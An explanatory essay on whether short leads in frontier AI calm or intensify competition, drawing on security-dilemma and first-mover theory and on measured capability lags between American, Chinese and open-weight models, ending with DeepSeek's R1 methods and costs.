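# Fast-following, distillation and falling prices in AI: do short leads calm the race or drive it?

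## What is the security dilemma, and what does it assume about moving first?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Their developers usually keep the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds) on their own servers and charge for use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run them.

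When one developer reaches a new capability, rivals usually match it within weeks or months, and its price falls quickly. This gap in time is the first developer's lead and the follower's lag. Short leads might calm the race, since there is little point in rushing to build something a rival will soon have too. They might also keep every developer racing, since no one's position is ever safe. Both arguments draw on the security dilemma, a theory about states and war, and on business research into whether moving first is an advantage.

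### Jervis's two variables

In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), with the British navy as one example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also cut off any other country from its trade and colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry, whatever Britain intended.

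Jervis uses simple two-player games in which each side either cooperates or defects, which in an arms contest means holding back or building. The most important payoff in his account is the loss a side suffers if it holds back and the other builds. If that loss is small, a state can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. If it is ruinous, the state has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about the size of this loss. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

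Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
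| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars | A dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible ways to be safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right cell. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, largely because of what its leaders believed. Each side thought that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation and win an irreversible advantage, and each knew the other thought so too. The war showed that they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. At sea, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal forts made attack hopeless, so the navies prepared to defend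 themselves and felt no pressure to move first.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, welfare is highest when defence is strong, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. As offence gains, welfare falls and then rises again, with the worst point somewhere in the middle, so not every shift towards offence makes matters worse.

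### Pre-emption, prevention and arms racing

The word "race" covers at least three motives, and a short lead need not affect them all in the same way.

Pre-emption means acting now because the rival seems about to act. Prevention means acting now because the balance of power is shifting and a later fight would go worse, even if the rival has no plans to act. Arms racing means building to keep up with the rival, whether or not one intends to strike.

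Jervis separates arms racing from the urge to strike first by splitting the question of offensive advantage in two. The first question is whether it costs more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, which mainly affects arms races. If it costs less, each reply can be smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the spiral dies down. The second is whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces already in hand, which affects how a crisis goes. The two answers often coincide, but they can differ, so a change that removes the reason to strike first may leave the arms race as it was.

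Preventive war is a response to a threat expected later. Bismarck called it "committing suicide from fear of death", though Jervis also quotes him as saying that no government which regarded war as inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the idea to the United States and China. They note that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They doubt that either country would do so lightly, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. But they do not rule it out if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

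The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of pre-emption in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other will shoot. Each may also fear that the other is afraid, and that fear is itself a reason to shoot first.

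In Schelling's numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Neither side wants war, since even a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much as peace. Now suppose there is some probability *p* that the other side will attack anyway, through error or irrationality.

- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 0.5.
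- Attacking is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5.

At *p* = 0.2, waiting is better, with a payoff of 0.7 against 0.4 for attacking. At *p* = 0.8, attacking is better, with a payoff of 0.1 against −0.2 for waiting. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5. More generally, if a surprise attack gains the attacker *h* and the victim loses the same amount, waiting is better only while *p* is below 1 − *h*. Attacking first becomes better once the chance of being attacked exceeds 90% if *h* is 0.1, or 10% if *h* is 0.9.

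A side that trusts its rival compares attacking with peace, and waits. If it is sure the rival will attack, peace is no longer an option, so it compares attacking first with attacking second and chooses to attack first. This second comparison drives pre-emption, and it explains how two sides that both sincerely prefer peace can both end up attacking.

(Whether fears really multiply each other is less clear than the story suggests. When Schelling modelled two calculating players who both knew *p*, they did not: either the initial risk was too low to matter or it made attack certain. He got the spiral back by letting the reaction be a matter of degree. A frightened side might set its warning system to respond to weaker evidence, for example, which makes a false alarm likelier and frightens the other side in turn.)

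Jervis gives a civilian example of how to reduce the pressure to move first. White Rhodesians in the 1970s, he supposes, would stay in the country if most of the others stayed. In an exodus, though, each would want to be among the first out, because late leavers would get less for their property. Guaranteeing fair payment to anyone who left would therefore make people more likely to stay, because those who left last would get more than they otherwise would. Quick imitation could conceivably reduce the pressure on AI developers in the same way, by making second place worth nearly as much as first, though the remaining gap would differ from company to company.

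### What companies do in place of striking first

Haste is the closest AI companies can come to pre-emption, since they cannot mobilise against each other. A developer that expects a rival's release may start a training run (the long computation that produces a model) before it is ready, or cut short its testing and release early. It may also sign up customers or buy up scarce chips before the rival can. As in Schelling's analysis, the company compares what it gets by arriving a month ahead with what it gets by arriving a month behind. This comparison leaves out the possibility that everyone might be better off if they all waited.

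The analogy is loose because a state that loses to a surprise attack may cease to exist, whereas a company that comes second usually just loses some sales. By Jervis's reasoning, that ought to make waiting easier for companies. This applies less to a start-up that depends on its next round of investment and may not survive a bad year.

The other variable is how easily offence can be told from defence, which seems harder in AI than in most military technology. A company would buy the same chips to keep up as to pull ahead, so a rival can learn little about the company's intentions from its chip orders.

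### Is it better to be first?

Business scholars call the extra benefit of being early first-mover advantage. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery surveyed the evidence for it in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and traced it to three sources. A pioneer can gain a technological lead, through patents or experience that lowers its costs. It can take scarce assets before anyone else wants them. It can also benefit from switching costs, the trouble and expense customers face in moving to a later brand. They later added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

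Arriving late also has advantages. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a later handbook chapter by the same pair, describes how followers free-ride on the pioneer's research and its work in educating buyers, learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and wait until it is clear which design has won. It cites Edwin Mansfield's findings that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that 60% of such innovations had been duplicated within four years. Meanwhile, the pioneer may be stuck with equipment it has already paid for, or reluctant to undercut its own product. A fast follower is a company that plans on these advantages, letting others reach a capability first and matching it soon after at lower cost.

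The evidence on whether pioneers do well is mixed, partly because results depend on how studies measure success. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) describes a historical study of 36 product categories by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, in which 47% of market pioneers failed and the median pioneer led its market for only five years. Among companies that became early leaders without necessarily being first, only 8% failed. Lieberman and Montgomery question some of the study's labels, such as counting Xerox as a latecomer to copying when it arguably pioneered the plain-paper copier. They also report a review of 90 published tests, which suggests that the findings depend heavily on method. The likelihood of finding a benefit from pioneering rose from 8% when a study made none of four common design choices, such as judging success by market share, to 99% when it made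 all four. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

Most of this research concerns consumer goods and manufacturing, so its percentages should not be applied to AI. The mechanisms apply more readily, and one of them fairly clearly puts the pioneer at a disadvantage. In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman notes that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog.

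### Three properties of a lead

How much a developer gains by rushing depends on how long its lead lasts, what the developer earns in that time, and whether the lead can become permanent.

Leads have been getting shorter for a century. A study of 46 major product innovations, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86. In AI the wait is now usually months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments which drop safety rules to win an AI race are assuming a durable lead that the technology does not offer. That may be right about the technology, but it doesn't settle how anyone will behave, as 1914 suggests. Rendall and colleagues similarly note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, but that even an unfounded fear of a first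 strike could make states quick to attack.

How much a first mover earns does not depend only on how long its lead lasts. Money market funds are very easy to copy, yet first movers in that business averaged 29.2% of the market, against 19.2% for those who came second. But these figures measure market share, not profit. In a large sample of businesses, pioneers were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

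The examples differ most in whether the advantage lasted. When European mobile networks moved from 2G to 3G, the pioneers of 2G lost their advantage in both market share and profit, according to research described in the UCLA Anderson Review. In memory chips, Samsung stayed ahead even though each of its leads was temporary. It was first with each new generation, earned high profits before competitors arrived, and spent them on being first with the next. An AI developer might go further if its models took over designing their successors. If that let it pull away permanently, a head start of a few weeks could matter as much as the general staffs of 1914 thought a head start in mobilisation did.

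## How long does a lead at the frontier last?

A new best model usually keeps its place for about seven weeks before another American release, often from the same company, overtakes it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, between four and ten months behind. These figures depend on which tests one uses, whether one looks back or forward in time, and whether one counts unreleased models.

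### One scale for many tests

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They can't use a single benchmark to track a lead over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, therefore combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

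The method comes from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

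score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer fits all these numbers at once, finding the values that best match the models' actual scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, and a model at 160 should score 88%. Models at 170 and 180 are just as far apart, but they should score 98% and 99.8%. They would look nearly equal on that benchmark, and only a harder benchmark would show the difference clearly.

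Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. Epoch calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

### Looking back and looking forward

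A follower's lag can be backward-looking, meaning the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level, or forward-looking, meaning the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. People who quote a figure for "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag, because it can already be measured, while the forward-looking lag has to be forecast. But a company deciding whether to rush cares more about the forward-looking lag, because that is how long its new advantage will last.

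Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, is one example. The table gives its ECI score and those of three American models, first in Epoch's data from May 2026 and then in its data from 1 September, after newer test results had changed the fit.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score in May | Score in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
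| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 153.06 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 161.71 |

On the May scores, GPT-5 was just below K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro was above it, so K2.6 had a backward lag of five months. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 7.75 points higher. At 14 points a year, closing that gap takes about six and a half months, which is K2.6's forward lag.

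With the September scores, the backward lag is still five months, but the gap to GPT-5.5 Pro grows to 10.7 points and the forward lag to about nine months. The models had not changed, so estimates of this kind are uncertain by at least a couple of months.

Dividing by 14 also assumes that the follower improves at the frontier's pace, which may not be true. We can check a forward lag only after the follower reaches the leader's earlier level. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro's level by half a point, six months after Google reached it. Moonshot took almost eight months to reach that level.

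Because labs release models at intervals, a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. An analyst can use both models' release dates to give the lag as a range, or fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the time between the lines at the same score. scaling01 did both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary score was close to those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gave a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines gave 6.1 months. Extending the Chinese line to the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, gave a forward lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14.

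Trend lines are less sensitive to who happened to release a model last week. But they also smooth over real breaks in the trend, so a follower that has suddenly sped up will look further behind than it is.

### Open-weight followers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each level of capability, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. It counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, was treated as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The gap varied widely over the period and disappeared for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drew level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

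Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. This test favours the open-weight model, which only had to score higher in 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points at 14 points a year is nearly seven months.

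Kimi K2.6's lag depends on whether its 1.85-point deficit to Gemini 3 Pro counts as a tie. If it does, the lag is measured from 11 December, when OpenAI overtook Gemini, and falls from five months to just over four.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the two figures were calculated differently. The earlier one averages the lag over levels of capability, while the later one averages it over days, and a daily count of the lag goes up every day that open-weight developers release nothing better.

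Both figures rest largely on public benchmarks, where followers seem to do unusually well. In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The results are based on about 110 such measurements.

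The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. Some may train on questions that have leaked into their data, and others may keep adjusting a model as long as its scores rise. Epoch AI gives the same reason why its own estimate of four months may be too low.

Private tests can err in the other direction, by overstating the lead. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold by luck. Still, the private figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, where models haven't been trained on the questions.

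### Hacking skills

Two governments have studied how well open-weight models can break into computer systems. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude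 Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap between the tests was wider for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

So followers may be further behind on long, unsupervised work than on short problems. AISI considers this evidence weaker than the rest because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so its estimate of the lag is probably slightly too long.

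The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Claude Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks earlier, was among the models that beat it. This result and AISI's figure of four months can both be right, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the best models on the market, while AISI compared it with the models it had matched.

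The American agency also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. DeepSeek's model scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The puzzles' makers measured Opus 4.6 at about 69%, so the test set-up alone can change a score by about six points.

By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Z.ai's own results made the gap look much smaller. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models that Z.ai compared it with.

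CyberGym is a poor test of a lead, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that it is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, where the best models can still improve, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models even in Z.ai's own figures.

### China and the United States

The longest series compares the best Chinese model with the best American one, whether or not they are open. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap at about 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and 9 in November 2025. SCSP read these values off Epoch AI's chart by eye, and the gap for November 2025 is closer to 7 points in Epoch's September 2026 scores.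 Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Early in the series, a forward lag would have greatly overstated the time Chinese developers needed to catch up. The frontier was moving at 6 points a year in 2023, so a gap of 26 points would have looked like more than four years of work. Chinese developers closed nearly all of it in 16 months, because a follower that still has ground to make up can improve much faster than the frontier.

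Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again in July 2026. The preliminary score that scaling01 used was 155.5, but by September, with more results in, Epoch AI put K3 at 157.3. Claude Fable 5, the best American model in the same data, scored 162.5, about 5 points higher. Less than three months before K3, K2.6 had been nearly 11 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had passed K3's level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the backward lag was a little over four months.

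K3's distance from the frontier varied widely across other tests. According to scaling01, Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three models were less than two months old. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third in the world, with a backward lag of only about a month and a half. Yet on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

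These results reflect K3's uneven abilities. It was excellent at coding and web page design but weak at advanced mathematics. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or carrying out tasks with software tools, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to tool use and short coding problems. The lead may have almost vanished for a customer who wants a website, but it is still half a year or more for a mathematician.

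The researchers who used 17 benchmarks think the gap is widening. In their data it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. scaling01 also finds no sign that the American and Chinese ECI trend lines will meet. Anthropic's models were improving by about 18 points a year, or 25 including an estimate for Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Applied to the Artificial Analysis index, the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but scaling01 distrusts this projection because of what the index measures.

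The newest estimates are longer than the four-month estimate from May 2026, but they cover narrower skills. The estimate for hacking is 6 to 7 months, and Epoch AI reported in September that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at working out from photographs how furniture fits together. The gap in general ability has gone up and down too much to draw a confident conclusion. It grew during 2025, was larger still in April 2026, and had halved by July.

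The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The frontier now moves more than twice as fast as it did before reasoning models, so a follower four months behind today has a larger capability gap to close than one four months behind in 2023. A few months' lead therefore gives the leader a larger advantage than it used to, at least while it lasts.

### The leading American companies

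Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American company, so the leader's closest rivals are also American. Scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show which company had the highest-scoring public model at each date.

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
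| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still ahead on 1 September | at least 84 |

Thirteen models held the top score in this period, for a median of 52 days each. Google took the lead twice and lost it within about three weeks each time. OpenAI released ten of the thirteen models and held the lead for six or seven months at a stretch, mainly by beating its own top score before another company did. Samsung similarly built a long lead in memory chips from a series of short ones.

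The margins were often small. Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so some of these leads are effectively ties. Companies that are not first can also be further behind than the table suggests. Measured against the frontier's trend since April 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind. xAI has always been at least a month behind, and at worst 11.5 months.

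The best-documented case of one leading company matching another came in April 2026 and involved hacking skills. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to roughly 50 companies to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. On the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company from start to finish.

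The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and had never completed "Cooling Tower", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

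Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version of Mythos since 7 April, while the institute's first results came from an earlier stage of the model's development. OpenAI had therefore matched a version that Anthropic had already improved on. Several of the tests that people first used to compare the two models were also close to saturated, which made a large difference hard to see.

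Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Allowing for the 16 days between the two models, Anthropic's lead was worth about four months of ordinary progress. The 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. The index also mostly measures skill at exploiting known flaws, and Epoch found much less evidence that Mythos was better than earlier models at discovering flaws.

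Mythos Preview's cost narrowed its lead further. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW tested it against GPT-5.5 and found it clearly better at spotting vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had said that Mythos could cost five times as much as its Opus models, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

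These lags are all measured between public announcements, but companies have their models before they announce them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement in April, though scaling01 notes that partners may have received a different version. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller model derived from Mythos, reached the general public only on 9 June. The length of the lead therefore depends on whether it is measured from February, April or June.

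Epoch AI's May estimate leaves out models like Mythos Preview because they lack enough public test results to get an ECI score. It notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its four-month estimate probably understates the true gap. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had both finished training much larger, unreleased models, and that K3 had caught up with a generation of models that its rivals were already moving beyond. American companies also seem to spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the gap.

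Followers also hold models back. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The bias probably still favours the followers, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have made their reputations by publishing their best work.

The companies have the same difficulty, because each can test its rivals' public models but has to guess at the ones they are using internally. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model, while Anthropic's staff were already working with Mythos internally.

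## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show about catching up?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case of a follower catching up quickly. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. It also published its methods and some of its costs in unusual detail, so outsiders can see fairly well what catching up involved.

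| Release | Date | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | December 2024 | A general model that answers without long reasoning, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 |
| R1 | January 2025 | V3's base model with further training in reasoning |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | An improved R1 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | One model that can answer with or without long reasoning |
| V3.2 | December 2025, after a trial version in September | Cheaper handling of long texts and more training in reasoning and tool use |

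### How DeepSeek made R1

R1 began as V3's base model, which had been trained only to predict text. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which makes it far cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters every time.

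DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes successful approaches more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned from problems whose answers a computer could check. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, software ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between set markers, but did not grade the reasoning itself or supply worked solutions written by humans.

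To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training program compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change at once. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

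Before GRPO, the standard method usually trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict an answer's score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and start over. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

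### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
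| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where DeepSeek had concentrated its training, but trailed it on factual knowledge. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. So R1's mathematical ability was mostly real rather than the result of practice on old questions.

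R1 came out on 20 January 2025, about five weeks after the version of o1 in the table and just over four months after o1-preview, the first model in the series. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a longer lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored R1 about 12 points below o1 on their own mix of tests. They found that DeepSeek closed this gap only with the May update, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

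Four months is probably the best estimate of how long DeepSeek took to get the new kind of training working after OpenAI showed it could be done. It may have taken less, because DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to help train V3, so it already had one by December.

### What the releases cost

The figure that made DeepSeek famous, about $5.6 million, is its estimate of the computing cost of V3's final training run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of this went on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. That stage took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

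DeepSeek said the figure left out its earlier research and trial runs. The figure is only a rental price multiplied by hours, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data.

The figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So V3 was efficient, but it still fit the known relationship between a model's size and the computing needed to train it.

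DeepSeek didn't give a cost for R1 until September 2025, when a version of its paper appeared in *Nature*. The figure was $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. The total doesn't include preparatory experiments on a smaller model with older chips.

DeepSeek's total spending was much larger than the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. He was relying on SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek had not confirmed the number. If the number is right, renting that many chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, more than 150 times the cost of the final run. The comparison is rough, because some of the chips were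 cheaper types and some were presumably busy serving users. But $876 million is closer to what a company has to spend to be able to make a model like V3. People who compared $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

### Why following is cheaper

A follower saves money even if it takes nothing from the leader's models, mainly because it knows the goal can be reached. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be a further saving.

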